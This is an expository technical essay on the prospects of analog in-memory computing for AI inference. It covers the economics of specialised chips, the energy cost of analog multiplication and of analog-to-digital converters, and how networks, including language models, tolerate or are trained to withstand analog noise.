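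Before they began, Anton's designers made the calculation described in the previous section. They assumed that ordinary chips would become about ten times as fast during five years of development, and aimed for a thousandfold gain. *The Specialized High-Performance Network on Anton 3* (2022) reports that each of the first two generations was at least 100 times as fast as the best general-purpose machine when it entered service. Shaw and Moraes (2021), in *Anton 3*, report that the third generation was also over 100 times as fast, and used about a tenth of the energy per simulated microsecond. For a simulation of 2.2 million atoms, the lead is 460-fold, according to *From Byte to Bench to Bedside* (2023).

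A designer told The Next Platform that one Anton 3 chip is only about 20 times as fast as an A100. The rest of the machine's lead comes from 512 chips working on one simulation over a purpose-built network.

Anton fails Thompson and Spanuth's test. In 2021 The Next Platform knew of four machines, or about 2,000 chips if each had the full 512. Under the test, a chip with a hundredfold lead needs a volume of 15,000 even when its rivals improve slowly. The machines exist because David Shaw, who made a fortune from a hedge fund, pays for them and wants the science. By 2023 his company had six drugs in human trials, two of them developed entirely in-house, according to The Next Platform. Special-purpose hardware can therefore survive at low volume if its owner profits from the results and doesn't need to sell the machine, but few analog companies have had such an owner.

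### Two that failed

Lisp machines were workstations for AI programmers, with special circuits that checked the type of each piece of data while calculating with it. They lost to cheaper general-purpose computers. Their makers had sold perhaps 7,000 by 1988, and the best-known maker, Symbolics, filed for bankruptcy in 1993. The circuits made Lisp programs run faster, but a better compiler could give an ordinary workstation some of the same speed at no hardware cost. Lisp machines were probably a few times faster at most, and with so few sales, that small lead could not repay the cost of developing new processors while ordinary workstations were improving quickly.

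Nervana failed in a rapidly growing market. Intel bought the company in 2016 for over $350 million to get a digital chip for training neural networks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Stops Nervana Development, Shifts Focus to Habana*. Nvidia's GPUs did not yet have tensor cores, so a specialised design could have had a large lead. But Nervana's first chip was used only for software development, and its successor did not launch until late 2019, two years after Nvidia began selling tensor cores.

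Intel cancelled the successor to Nervana's first chip two months after launch, having just bought a rival, Habana, for about $2 billion. WikiChip Fuse's *Intel Axes Nervana Just Two Months After Launch* called Nervana's design superior on paper and the decision puzzling. It suggested that Intel most likely switched to Habana because large customers, including Facebook, preferred it. Nobody had published independent benchmarks for either company, so we don't know whether Nervana had a lead or how large it was. Nervana's first chip used an unusual number format, Flexpoint, which caused trouble for programmers, and Intel later replaced it with a format from Google. Very few of Nervana's chips reached users.

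### Where analog circuits have lasted

The TPU, the Bitcoin chips and Anton are all digital, and their designers used manufacturing processes that the wider chip industry had already paid for. Google made the first TPU with 28-nanometre technology, a generation behind the Intel processor it beat. Bitcoin chips went from 130 nanometres to 16 in under three years. *The Anton 3 ASIC* (Adams, Batson and colleagues, 2021) reports that the Anton chips went from 90 nanometres to 40 and then 7, while their transistor count rose from 0.2 billion to 31.8 billion. These specialists got new transistors at the same time as everyone else, or chose older ones because they were cheap. An analog designer can buy the same processes but gains less from smaller transistors.

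Analog circuits have kept their place in radio receivers and sensors because the signals there start out analog. A phone's antenna delivers a faint, continuously varying voltage, often mixed with much stronger signals on nearby frequencies. Analog circuits have to amplify it and filter out the interference before a converter can turn it into numbers. Digital chips can only take over the work after conversion, though designers have moved the converter closer to the antenna as converters have improved. Synaptics divided its touchpad's work the same way, with analog circuits before conversion and digital ones after it.

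This does little for a language model, because its text inputs and its weights are already stored as bits. An analog chip has to convert them to voltages or currents and then convert the results back, whereas a radio needs only one conversion anyway. Analog chips are a better fit for small networks that detect a spoken word or movement, because those inputs start as analog signals.

### Does AI meet the conditions?

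AI easily meets the condition about money. The purchases in The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* would cover a fixed cost of $500 million about a thousand times over. AI chips are also expensive to manufacture, so their makers can spread a large fixed cost over fewer of them. If a chip costs $500 million to design and $5,000 to make, the ratio of these costs is a sixth of the one in Thompson and Spanuth's example. A tenfold lead over fast-improving rivals then needs about 28,000 chips, fewer than the 40,000 GPUs in the single Nvidia site described earlier. A twofold lead needs only about 167,000.

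A few companies buy so many chips that one customer could be enough to sustain a supplier of specialised chips. *ASIC Clouds* (Magaki, Khazraee and colleagues, 2016) argued that a whole data centre of such chips can be worth its cost when a computation is large and constant. But having only a few buyers also makes a supplier vulnerable, as Nervana found when large customers preferred another chip.

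AI's arithmetic also suits specialised chips. Thompson and Spanuth list four properties of tasks that gain from specialisation: many calculations can run in parallel, they arrive in a regular pattern, they need few trips to memory, and they tolerate low precision. Neural networks clearly have three of these, but it is doubtful that they need few trips to memory. Four of the six networks in Google's 2017 tests were limited by the speed of the TPU's memory, and Jouppi and colleagues estimated that faster memory of the kind in the K80 GPU would have tripled the TPU's actual speed. This memory limit is one of the better arguments for in-memory computing, because a chip that multiplies weights where it stores them doesn't have to fetch them.

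The case is stronger still where electric power is limited, which the model leaves out because it includes only the price of chips. If a site can't get more electricity, a chip that does twice as much useful work per joule doubles what the site can sell, so the site's owner may pay more for it. Power already matters this much in Bitcoin, where miners unplug a machine once it earns less than its electricity costs. Smaller buyers are also limited by price and cooling. Manuel Botija of the chip company Axelera told Stevens (2026), in *Power-efficient inference chips let enterprises own AI hardware*, that a GPU rack costs at least $1 million and usually needs liquid cooling, while an ordinary company's air-cooled racks can handle 20 to 30 kilowatts. Botija sells an alternative, but these limits do apply to anyone without a new data centre.

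### Software and changing networks

Several fast, specialized digital chips failed because of software problems. IBM, Sony and Toshiba's Cell processor had its first major use in the PlayStation 3 in 2006, and its makers ended the line three years later, partly because it was so hard to program. GPUs were already in almost every computer, but few programmers used them for anything except graphics until languages such as Nvidia's CUDA made other uses easier to program.

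AI developers have lowered this barrier by mostly describing networks in high-level frameworks that can run on different chips. The six networks on Google's first TPU took only 100 to 1,500 lines of code each. At $11 per line, rewriting the longest would cost $16,500. The compiler, the software that translates a network into efficient instructions for a particular chip, costs more. In *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i*, Patterson (2021) ranks compatibility between compilers above the ability to run old machine code, and says that Google can deploy a network faster if a new TPU handles it the way earlier ones did. Analog chips make that harder because their errors vary from chip to chip.

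The networks also change. Jouppi and colleagues recorded how Google's TPU use was split among four types of network. Three of these were recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, convolutional networks, which mostly handle images, and Transformers, which are the basis of language models.

| Type of network | July 2016 | April 2019 | February 2020 | October 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
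| Simple layered and recommendation networks | 61% | 27% | 25% | 24% |
| Recurrent | 29% | 21% | 29% | 2% |
| Convolutional | 5% | 24% | 18% | 12% |
| Transformer | none | 21% | 28% | 57% |

The columns aren't strictly comparable, because the first and third cover inference, the second covers inference and training, and the last covers only training. Still, no chip designer in 2016 could have known that Transformers would make up more than half of the training. SemiAnalysis' *Google AI Infrastructure Supremacy* puts the time from starting a chip to deploying it in volume at about four years. At that pace, a team that started a chip for recurrent networks in February 2020 would have delivered it in 2024, well after Google had largely stopped training them.

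Google responded by specialising less. Norman Jouppi, who led the TPU's design, told Gartenberg that his team was sure only that future models would use tensor math, meaning arithmetic on large arrays of numbers. He said it was better to give up the last 10–20% of optimisation than to have the chip become obsolete after a year. *Anton 3 Capabilities and Enhanced Sampling* (Mackenzie, Robinson-Mosher and de Waal, 2025) explains that Anton's engineers similarly included programmable cores alongside the fixed circuits, partly to hedge against uncertainty about the algorithms.

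Networks have kept using matrix multiplication through every change in the table, which favours analog arrays. But Transformers also multiply matrices that the network has just calculated. An array whose weights are slow to write, as ETANN's were, can't do that efficiently, so its designers have to add digital circuits for those steps.

### Why not a digital specialist?

Everything that makes AI attractive for an analog chip also applies to a specialised digital one, and the digital chip's designers know in advance that its arithmetic will be exact. AI's appeal has already drawn investors. Peddie counts more than 100 private companies making AI processors, with $28 billion invested, in *AI processor start-ups, the money continues to flow in*. Most of the well-known ones are digital.

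The largest buyers of AI chips are already designing their own. Jouppi and colleagues report that Google does over 90% of its training on TPUs, and Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have their own designs. A company that designs its own chip pays no markup to Nvidia, so the chip can be worth building even if it is no faster than a GPU. Google's Ironwood, announced in 2025, comes in groups of up to 9,216 chips that together do 42.5 billion billion 8-bit operations per second, according to The Next Platform's *With “Ironwood” TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor*. That is about 4,600 trillion per chip, 50 times the speed of the first TPU ten years earlier. To sell to Google, an analog company has to outperform Ironwood's successor at running Google's own neural networks.

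Independent digital companies have tried more radical designs, some of which attack the same problem as in-memory computing:

- Groq, whose founder Jonathan Ross worked on the first TPU, keeps a network's weights in fast memory on the chips and spreads a large network over many of them. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed its technology and hired Ross.
- Cerebras makes a single processor from a whole silicon wafer, so data seldom has to leave the chip. OpenAI agreed in January 2026 to buy 750 megawatts of its computing capacity.
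- Tensordyne stores numbers as logarithms, which turns multiplication into addition and so saves energy in the operation that analog designers also want to make cheaper.
- Axelera does its arithmetic inside the memory array, with digital circuits. Its Europa chip has been shipping since September 2026, and it has announced a 400-watt design for data centres, according to Stevens.

Axelera is the most direct challenge to analog in-memory computing because it offers the same saving in data movement without analog errors or converters. If a specialist's idea works, Nvidia can also license it, as in its deal with Groq, and sell it with software that customers already use.

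This is a strong argument against analog as a business, but the fourth TPU was less than twice as fast as the A100, so digital specialists may have little left to gain from removing a GPU's overhead, now that Nvidia has removed most of it too. A large further gain would then have to come from making the arithmetic or the data movement itself more efficient, and analog circuits are one of the few candidates. A large buyer could also reduce the risk by putting analog arrays inside its own digital chip, where its existing compiler and digital circuits would handle everything else. This would be worthwhile only if the arrays, including their converters, beat the digital multipliers they replaced.

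## What does an analog multiplication cost in energy?

An analog array uses less energy than the digital multipliers it replaces only if its multiplications save more energy than its converters use. Both amounts depend heavily on precision, and a layer with a few cells is enough to show why.

### Multiplying with resistors

The simplest array is a grid of wires with a programmable resistor at each crossing. By Ohm's law, the current through a resistor is the voltage across it times its conductance, the inverse of its resistance. If the voltage stands for an input and the conductance for a weight, the current stands for their product.

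The earlier layer has inputs 5 and 1 and weights (2, 3) and (1, 4). If 0.1 volts represents an input of 1 and 10 microsiemens of conductance represents a weight of 1, then a current of 1 microampere represents a product of 1.

1. Digital-to-analog converters put 0.5 volts on the first row wire and 0.1 volts on the second.
2. In the first column, cells of 20 and 30 microsiemens pass 10 and 3 microamperes. The currents join on the column wire, and by Kirchhoff's law 13 microamperes flow out.
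3. In the second column, cells of 10 and 40 microsiemens pass 5 and 4 microamperes, and 9 flow out.
4. An analog-to-digital converter at the end of each column turns the current into a binary number.

All four multiplications happen at once, and a larger array would also take a single step. If the voltages stay on for 10 nanoseconds, the four cells use 82 femtojoules, or about 20 for each multiply-accumulate (MAC). With other voltages and resistances, the energy can easily be higher. Murmann (2021) calculates in *Mixed-Signal Computing for Deep Neural Network Inference* that half a volt across 10,000 ohms for 10 nanoseconds uses 250 femtojoules. A good digital processor needs only 150 to 200 for an 8-bit MAC, including access to its local memory. Higher resistances would use less energy, but they tend to vary more from cell to cell.

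A conductance can't be negative, so designers often store each weight in a pair of cells and subtract one current from the other. A weight of −3 is then 0 in the first cell and 3 in the second. Alternatively, they add a constant to every weight so that none is negative, then subtract the constant's effect at the end (Xiao, Feinberg and colleagues, 2021, *On the accuracy of analog neural network inference accelerators*).

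Many cells also can't hold enough distinct levels for a whole weight, so designers spread the weight over several cells, a technique called bit slicing. The 6-bit weight 58, for example, equals 7 × 8 + 2, so a cell in one column holds 7 and a cell in another holds 2. Digital circuits multiply the first column's result by 8 and add the second column's. Designers can also slice the inputs and apply them one bit at a time, which reduces the digital-to-analog converter to an on-off switch. But every slice of the weights and every slice of the inputs needs its own conversion at the bottom of the column. Capacitors can combine the input slices before conversion, which Xiao and colleagues consider feasible for 8-bit inputs, but noise limits how many bits they can combine this way.

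### Adding charge instead of current

Programmable resistors are hard to make alike. A memristor's resistance depends on the voltages previously applied to it, and typically varies by 5–30% between devices or between one write and the next (Sadoun, Farsa and colleagues, 2026, *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors*). Metal capacitors on an ordinary chip match to about 1%, even at capacitances below a femtofarad, so some designers add charge instead of current.

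In a switched-capacitor array, each cell has a memory bit, a logic gate and a small capacitor. Suppose the inputs and weights are single bits and a column has 256 rows. Each gate multiplies its input by the stored weight and charges the capacitor to 1 volt if the product is 1. Otherwise, the capacitor stays at 0. The circuit then connects all the capacitors in the column, which spreads their charge evenly. If 64 of the 256 products are 1, the shared voltage is 64/256 of a volt, or 0.25 volts. Each additional product of 1 raises it by 3.9 millivolts.

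The remaining mismatch has little effect because the errors partly cancel, so the error in the sum grows only with the square root of the number of rows. Murmann calculates that with 1% matching, a column would need more than 10,000 rows before the error reached a single step.

Charging a half-femtofarad capacitor to 1 volt takes half a femtojoule. Complete 1-bit chips that compute with capacitors have used about 4 femtojoules per MAC or less, including memory accesses at the edge of the array. But Murmann found that digital chips with a similar layout could come close to that figure. A 1-bit multiplication takes only one digital gate, so analog circuits can't save much energy on it. They could save more on longer numbers, where a digital multiplier needs many gates, as long as noise doesn't prevent it.

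### The price of an extra bit

The thermal fluctuation of a capacitor's voltage, kT/C in mean square, sets the price of precision. Suppose a designer wants n bits from a voltage range V. One step is V/2^n, and the fluctuation should be no more than, say, a quarter of a step:

kT/C = (V ÷ (4 × 2^n))²

Solving for C and multiplying by V² gives the energy needed to charge the capacitor:

CV² = 16kT × 4^n

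Each extra bit therefore costs four times the energy, whatever the supply voltage. At room temperature the minimum is:

- 4 bits: 0.017 femtojoules
- 8 bits: 4.3 femtojoules
- 12 bits: 1,100 femtojoules
- 16 bits: 285,000 femtojoules

At 4 bits, this minimum is far below the half femtojoule that a small capacitor needs, so the designer can add a bit or two without using more energy to overcome noise. By 12 bits, noise determines how much energy the multiplication needs.

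Digital energy use rises far more slowly with precision than analog energy use. According to *The Norton Theorem for Quantum Circuits and Systems* (Cressman and Sarpeshkar, 2026), going from 8 bits to 16 doubles the energy of a digital addition, but multiplies the energy of an analog one by 65,536 if thermal noise is the limit. The energy of a digital multiplication rises only about fourfold. ACM Queue reports that one more bit can quadruple the power of a precise analog-to-digital converter, while the power of a digital circuit rises only slightly faster than its word length.

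### Sarpeshkar's crossover

The two energy curves cross because analog starts lower but rises much more steeply. Sarpeshkar (1998) made this comparison in *Analog Versus Digital* to explain how the human brain runs on 12 watts. The result, as summarised in the National Academies' *Frontiers of Engineering* (2012), is that analog computation is more energy-efficient at low precision and digital at high precision.

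The precision at which the curves cross depends on the task and the technology. Cressman and Sarpeshkar's redrawn graph uses arbitrary units for power, so it doesn't give a universal number of bits. For the MACs in neural networks, Murmann puts the crossover at typically around 8 bits. The crossover has probably moved towards lower precision since 1998, because logic gates now use far less energy and thermal noise hasn't changed. Better calibration and error correction can move it towards higher precision.

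Analog's advantage at low precision comes from using fewer parts. *Exploiting Inherent Error-Resiliency of Neuromorphic Computing to achieve Extreme Energy-Efficiency* (2018) compares a digital inverter with an analog amplifier, each made of two transistors, and says analog isn't always the better choice. It attributes analog's savings to doing a complex job with few transistors and accepting approximate answers. In the paper's view, digital would keep "the upper hand" where a designer can't accept those approximations.

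Sarpeshkar's own conclusion favoured neither side. The most efficient machine would be a hybrid that spreads the information over many wires, each with moderate precision. Cressman and Sarpeshkar illustrate this with a circuit that detects when 4,096 pulses have arrived. There are three ways to build it:

- A digital counter uses twelve 1-bit units.
- An analog counter adds a little charge to one capacitor at each pulse, and must distinguish 4,096 levels.
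- A hybrid uses three capacitors with 16 levels each. When one fills up, it resets and sends a single pulse to the next, like a carry in ordinary addition.

By the formula above, the hybrid's three 4-bit capacitors need about 22,000 times less energy than the single 12-bit one. The real saving is much smaller because the amplifiers and carries also use energy, but splitting the value across low-precision capacitors still saves energy.

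Bit slicing applies the same principle to a memory array, but a converter has to measure the sum in every column, which uses a lot of energy. The hybrid counter avoids this step because each unit passes on only a carry, so nothing has to measure the charge on a capacitor.

### What it takes to read a column

In a column of 256 cells that each store an integer from 0 to 31, with inputs of 0 or 1, the largest possible sum is 256 × 31 = 7,936. A 12-bit converter distinguishes only 4,096 values, so reading every sum exactly takes 13 bits.

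The general rule in *ISAAC*, by Shafiee, Nag and colleagues, is to add the base-2 logarithm of the number of rows, the bits in each input and the bits in each cell, then subtract one if the inputs or the cells have only one bit. For this column, that gives 8 + 1 + 5 − 1 = 13.

Shafiee's team modelled but did not build ISAAC, a detailed design for a memristor accelerator. They kept the converters small by using 128 rows, 2-bit cells and 1-bit inputs, which require 9 bits by the rule. They cut this to 8 bits by storing 3 minus each weight in columns where the weights were mostly large, which kept the sum below half its maximum. An extra column counted the inputs that were 1, so digital circuits could recover the true result.

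The converters used most of the power in each of ISAAC's computing units. Eight 8-bit converters drew 16 milliwatts, while the eight memristor arrays they served drew 2.4 milliwatts. The converters also took up 48 times as much area as the arrays.

Each analog-to-digital conversion in ISAAC used about 1.6 picojoules. One conversion covered 128 rows, so each small multiplication used about 12 femtojoules. But ISAAC was designed for 16-bit arithmetic, with each weight split across eight cells and each input delivered in 16 steps, so a full result needed 128 conversions. This cancelled the saving from sharing each conversion across 128 rows, and the converters used 1.6 picojoules for every 16-bit multiply-accumulate operation.

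Shafiee and colleagues still calculated a 5.5-fold improvement in energy for ISAAC over DaDianNao, a digital accelerator. ISAAC would compare less well with more recent digital arithmetic. Murmann cites a 16-bit digital multiply-accumulate operation in 28-nanometre technology that uses 75 femtojoules, about a twentieth of the energy of ISAAC's converters, though that figure excludes the energy needed to fetch the numbers from memory.

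### Sharing the converter

With less slicing, a tall column keeps the conversion energy per multiply-accumulate (MAC) low. If a conversion takes 1 picojoule and the column has 256 rows, the converter uses about 4 femtojoules per MAC. If noise determines the converter's energy, two more bits raise it to 16 picojoules per conversion, or about 62 femtojoules per MAC. The converter alone would then use more energy per MAC than many digital multipliers do.

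The penalty is smaller for low-precision converters, which noise doesn't limit. Murmann fitted a simple formula to data on published converters:

energy in femtojoules = 100 × bits + 0.001 × 4^bits

The two terms are about equal at 10 bits. Applied to a column of 256 rows, the formula gives these costs:

| Converter precision | Energy per conversion (picojoules) | Energy per MAC (femtojoules) |
|---|---|---|
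| 8 bits | 0.87 | 3.4 |
| 10 bits | 2.0 | 8 |
| 12 bits | 18 | 70 |
| 13 bits | 68 | 267 |

Reading the column of 32-level cells exactly would therefore use 267 femtojoules per MAC, more than a good digital processor uses for a complete 8-bit MAC. An 8-bit converter would cut the energy of the reading by a factor of almost 80, but the reading would be less exact.

Making columns taller eventually stops saving energy. When the number of rows quadruples, the largest possible sum also quadruples, but the typical spread of the sums only doubles because random variations partly cancel. *IMC-CLINIC* describes how the useful signal therefore occupies a shrinking fraction of the converter's range. The converter needs one more bit to distinguish the same differences. When the converter is noise-limited, the extra bit quadruples its energy use, which cancels the gain from sharing it among four times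 as many rows.

Murmann's full model includes this effect by adding the converter's energy per MAC to that of the capacitors and logic gates in each cell, for a 28-nanometre array with 1,152 rows. With 4-bit inputs and weights, the model predicts 3.8 femtojoules per MAC, or 526 TOPS/W. Murmann's formulas give about 11 femtojoules at 6 bits, about 78 at 8 bits, and more than 200 beyond that. The converter accounts for 28% of the total at 4 bits and 86% at 8 bits. Murmann expects analog to have trouble competing above 6 or 7 bits.

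The model also shows that converters need at least a few hundred rows to be efficient, which fits Sun and colleagues' finding that analog matched digital only in arrays larger than 64 by 64. Murmann found one chip that came fairly close to the 4-bit prediction, at 351 TOPS/W, but it used more advanced 7-nanometre technology and had a very small array.

### How exact does the reading have to be?

Murmann's 4-bit estimate already assumes an inexact reading of the sum. With 1,152 rows, the sum can take 259,201 values, which would require 18 bits, but the model uses a converter of about 9 bits. Xiao and colleagues argue that giving every possible sum its own converter level wastes energy. Many systems round the combined result before passing it to the next layer, so they discard some of the bits they used energy to convert. Designers have to choose some precision below the exact one, and how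 low they can go depends on how much rounding the network tolerates.

The usual methods for choosing the converter's precision give too many bits, according to Kavishwar and Shanbhag (2025), in *Compute SNR-Optimal Analog-to-Digital Converters for Analog In-Memory Computing*. Those methods minimize the difference between the converter's output and its input voltage. But the voltage at the bottom of a column contains noise, so a converter that tracks it closely also tracks the noise. The difference to minimize is the one between the output and the correct sum.

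With 1-bit inputs and weights, the correct sum is always a whole number, so the voltages cluster around evenly spaced levels. The older methods treat their distribution as a smooth bell curve. In one of Kavishwar and Shanbhag's examples, the levels are 39.4 millivolts apart and the noise has a standard deviation of 5 millivolts. If the converter switches from one output to the next halfway between two levels, rounding removes nearly all of the noise, because the noise has to reach almost four standard deviations to cause a mistake. If it switches close to a level, the same noise often produces the wrong output.

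The rare sums matter less than the common ones. In a column of 256 rows with random bits, where each product has a one-in-four chance of being 1, the average sum is 64 and nearly all sums lie between 43 and 85. A 6-bit converter has enough levels for that range, while covering all 257 possible sums takes 9 bits. The older methods could also ignore the extremes, but they didn't align the converter's steps with the whole-number sums.

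Kavishwar and Shanbhag wrote an algorithm that tests different ranges and step sizes, always keeping the steps aligned, and picks the combination with the smallest expected error. For a 256-row column of single-bit products, it needed 3 fewer bits than earlier methods and had 6 decibels less error, or about a quarter of the error power. The result is from a model of a 28-nanometre array, and the method works best when noise is much smaller than the gap between levels. Memristor arrays may need a more complicated model because their errors are less regular.

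The energy saved by removing three bits of resolution from a converter depends on where it starts. By Murmann's formula, going from 13 bits to 10 cuts the energy per conversion by a factor of 33, but going from 9 to 6 only about halves it. Kavishwar and Shanbhag report that converters account for up to 60% of the energy in the best current designs. At 60%, halving the converter's energy would make the design about 1.4 times as efficient, and a converter that used no energy would make it 2.5 times as efficient.

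Some designers instead build a converter that uses less energy. *A 33.6-136.2 TOPS/W Nonlinear Analog Computing-In-Memory Macro* describes one made from 30 extra rows of the array's own memory cells. These cells lower a reference voltage step by step, and a counter records when the reference passes the voltage from the multiplication. Making the steps uneven lets the converter also apply the function that normally follows each layer. The converter provides up to 5 bits, which was enough for the spoken-keyword task the designers tested.

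### 128 against 5

*IMC-CLINIC*'s figures of 128 TOPS/W for an analog circuit and 5 for a digital one work out to about 16 and 390 femtojoules per 8-bit MAC. The analog figure is plausible, although all three of the paper's authors are affiliated with EnCharge AI, which sells analog chips. The hardware that *IMC-CLINIC* models, which is based on the analog circuit, splits each 8-bit number into two 4-bit slices, so one multiplication takes four smaller ones. At Murmann's 3.8 femtojoules each, those four would use about 15 femtojoules.

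The comparison's weak point is still the age of the digital circuit. Its 390 femtojoules are about twice the figure Murmann gives for good digital processors around 2020. The table compares the same analog circuit with other digital designs, including the two digital in-memory designs mentioned earlier. It does not account for differences in operating conditions, or for differences in manufacturing except where 28 nanometres is specified.

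| Digital rival | TOPS/W at 8 bits | Energy per MAC (femtojoules) | Analog lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit from 2018, 28 nm | 5.13 | 390 | 25 |
| Good processors around 2020, with local memory | 10–13 | 150–200 | 10–13 |
| In-memory design from 2022, 28 nm | 36.5 | 55 | 3.5 |
| *SLICE-CiM*, in-memory design from 2026 | 31.35 | 64 | 4.1 |
| Arithmetic alone, 28 nm | about 107 | about 19 | 1.2 |

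The last row is the 75-femtojoule 16-bit MAC that Murmann cites, divided by four because a multiplier's energy grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. This is only an estimate, and no chip could run on arithmetic alone. But it suggests that analog multiplication at 8 bits uses barely less energy than digital multiplication. Most of the analog circuit's energy advantage over ordinary digital processors probably comes from leaving the weights in place instead of fetching them. A digital in-memory design saves much of that energy too, which would explain why the analog advantage over it is only about fourfold.

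A 3.5-fold lead is useful, but an analog circuit that didn't improve would lose it in 4.7 years if digital arithmetic keeps doubling in efficiency every 2.6 years, as it has on Nvidia's GPUs since 2017. Lower precision should help analog because the converter's energy falls steeply, but digital multipliers also use much less energy with shorter numbers. Murmann, who designs analog arrays, calls custom digital hardware "difficult to beat" and thinks analog could realistically achieve an advantage of 5 to 10 times only if designers get every part of the system right.

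Denser memory could increase the advantage. Adjusting cell sizes for manufacturing technology, Murmann gives 53 units for a programmable resistor and 290 for a capacitor cell built around ordinary on-chip memory. The resistors could hold more than five times as many weights in the same area, perhaps enough to keep a whole network on one chip and avoid the energy of fetching weights from outside. In Murmann's 2020 survey, chips with such memories did not yet stand out, because their resistances were hard to set accurately and varied over time.

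## Do neural networks tolerate analog errors?

When an analog computer simulated a missile, its output was a number, such as how far the missile would miss, and any error in the voltages changed that number. A neural network often only has to pick the option with the highest score. If an image classifier scores "cat" at 13 and "dog" at 9, an error of one point in each score leaves the answer unchanged. *Analog-memory-based 14nm Hardware Accelerator for Dense Deep Neural Networks including Transformers* makes a similar case for analog, arguing that conventional applications need high accuracy and true reproducibility, while deep networks can give competitive results with about 4 bits of precision.

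Neural networks tolerate less analog error when their decisions are close. Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *3D-NAND-CIM*, ran an image classifier with 11 million weights on a real chip from IBM and Micron that stores weights in flash memory. The chip's errors were about as large as those from rounding the weights to between 3 and 4 bits. With ten kinds of object to choose from, accuracy fell from 96.4% to 96.0%. With a hundred, which makes more of the decisions close, it fell from 79.8% to 76.6%.

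### Where the errors come from

In the small array described earlier, inputs of 0.5 and 0.1 volts across cells of 20 and 30 microsiemens gave a column current of 13 microamperes. Several things can change that result:

- Programming: the chip nudges each cell towards its target, checks it and repeats, but some error remains. If the first cell ends up at 21 microsiemens, the column gives 13.5.
- Drift: conductances change after programming. If both cells lose 5%, the column gives 12.35.
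- Read noise: the current fluctuates, so one reading might be 12.9 and the next 13.1.
- Voltage loss: the wires have resistance, so distant cells receive less voltage. At 0.48 volts, the first cell contributes 9.6 microamperes instead of 10.
- Conversion: a converter that covers 0 to 12 microamperes clips the result to 12. One that covers 0 to 60 in 16 levels has steps of 4, so it rounds the result to 12.

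The input converters also round and clip values. The type of memory determines which error matters most. Programming error dominated on the phase-change chip that IBM's researchers used as their model, while conversion error dominates in capacitor arrays.

### How small errors grow

Each layer of a network works on the previous layer's slightly wrong results and adds errors of its own. *Closing the accuracy gap between analog and digital AI* describes how these errors can accumulate through a large model. Still, real analog chips have run fairly small networks well. *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* describes a speech network with 45 million weights that ran across several chips without being retrained for them. Narayanan and colleagues list its accuracy loss as 0.9%.

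*Demonstration of transformer-based ALBERT model on a 14nm analog AI inference chip* reports a similar result for a small language model with 7.1 million distinct weights. On seven language tasks, the real chip's average accuracy was 1.8% lower than with ordinary digital arithmetic. Drift then lowered accuracy by about 5% over 30 days, but recalibration reduced this loss to less than 1%.

Models that write text one token at a time are more fragile, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. One wrong digit early in a calculation can ruin everything after it. In *Beyond Autoregression*, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026) used 16 real flash-based chips for the matrix arithmetic of Llama-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, and did the rest digitally. The model's score on school-level maths problems fell from 74.8% to 51.2%. They also tested LLaDA-8B, which fills in a whole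 passage gradually and leaves uncertain words until later, and its score fell only from 70.2% to 62.8%. The weights on these chips were typically off by about 15% of their size. They estimate that Llama-3-8B can tolerate an error of only about 3% before it loses a fiftieth of its score.

Language models also produce a few activations (the numbers passed between layers) that are far larger than the rest. Suppose most lie between −1 and 1 but one is 60. An 8-bit converter that covers −60 to 60 has steps of 0.47, so it rounds all the ordinary values to one of five levels. If it covers only −1 to 1, it clips the 60 to 1. A digital chip can calculate a suitable range for every token, but doing this in an analog chip adds a lot of overhead, so designers usually fix the range in advance. Unusually large weights cause a similar problem. The largest weight gets the highest conductance, so the others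 are pushed towards the bottom of the scale, where noise is large compared with the signal.

### Training a network to expect noise

Engineers can prepare a network by adding random errors while they train it. Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025), in *Analog Foundation Models*, did this at IBM for two small language models, Phi-3-mini and Llama-3.2-1B. They simulated the analog hardware, using noise measured on a real phase-change chip. Their procedure had four steps:

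1. The original model generates 20 billion tokens of text.
2. A copy of the model processes this text with random noise in its weights, typically 2–3% of the largest weight feeding each output.
3. The training software compares the copy's predictions with the original's and adjusts the copy's underlying weights to bring them closer.
4. After each adjustment, the software clips the largest weights.

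The noise favours weights whose exact values matter little. Clipping helped more than the noise did, because without extreme weights the others can spread over the whole range of conductances.

On nine benchmarks, Phi-3-mini averaged 70.0% on digital hardware and 62.0% with simulated analog noise. After the special training, it averaged 66.2% with noise, even though that test also included 8-bit converters. On maths problems, its score fell from 79.9% to 58.5% with noise, but was 71.4% after the special training. Noise also reduced the share of harmful requests the model refused from 82% to 73%, while the specially trained model refused 81%. The special training used less than 1% as many tokens as the original training, but it still took 96 older Nvidia GPUs about 230 hours.

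### Spreading out the large values

*Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026) avoids retraining by changing how the array represents each layer's numbers. Its main tool is a rotation, which mixes a group of numbers without losing information.

Suppose four inputs are 20, 1, 2 and 1, and their weights are 3, 1, 2 and 2. The correct sum is 60 + 1 + 4 + 2 = 67. To rotate four numbers, take half their total and subtract each of them in turn:

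- Half the inputs' total is 12, so the inputs become −8, 11, 10 and 11.
- Half the weights' total is 4, so the weights become 1, 3, 2 and 2.

The new sum is −8 + 33 + 20 + 22, which is again 67. But the largest input is now 11 instead of 20, so the converter can use smaller steps. With 15 levels centred on zero, the step shrinks from 2.9 to 1.6, and the total squared rounding error of the inputs falls from 2.7 to 0.35. Mixing more numbers spreads a single large value further, and in a group of 256 it shrinks to about a sixteenth of its size.

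The engineer rotates the weights once, before programming the array. The inputs change constantly, so a digital circuit has to rotate them during inference, using only additions, subtractions and simple scaling. Karfakis and Gupta mix only inputs that go to the same array. Mixing inputs across arrays would let one large input widen the range of sums in every array used for that layer, and each array's converter would then need larger steps.

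They also rotate the outputs by mixing the array's columns when they program it, then undo the mixing digitally after conversion. This keeps one column with large sums from setting the range for all the others, and it produced most of the improvement. Finally, they subtract each input's average value before the array processes it and add back the average's fixed contribution digitally, so the array handles only the part that varies.

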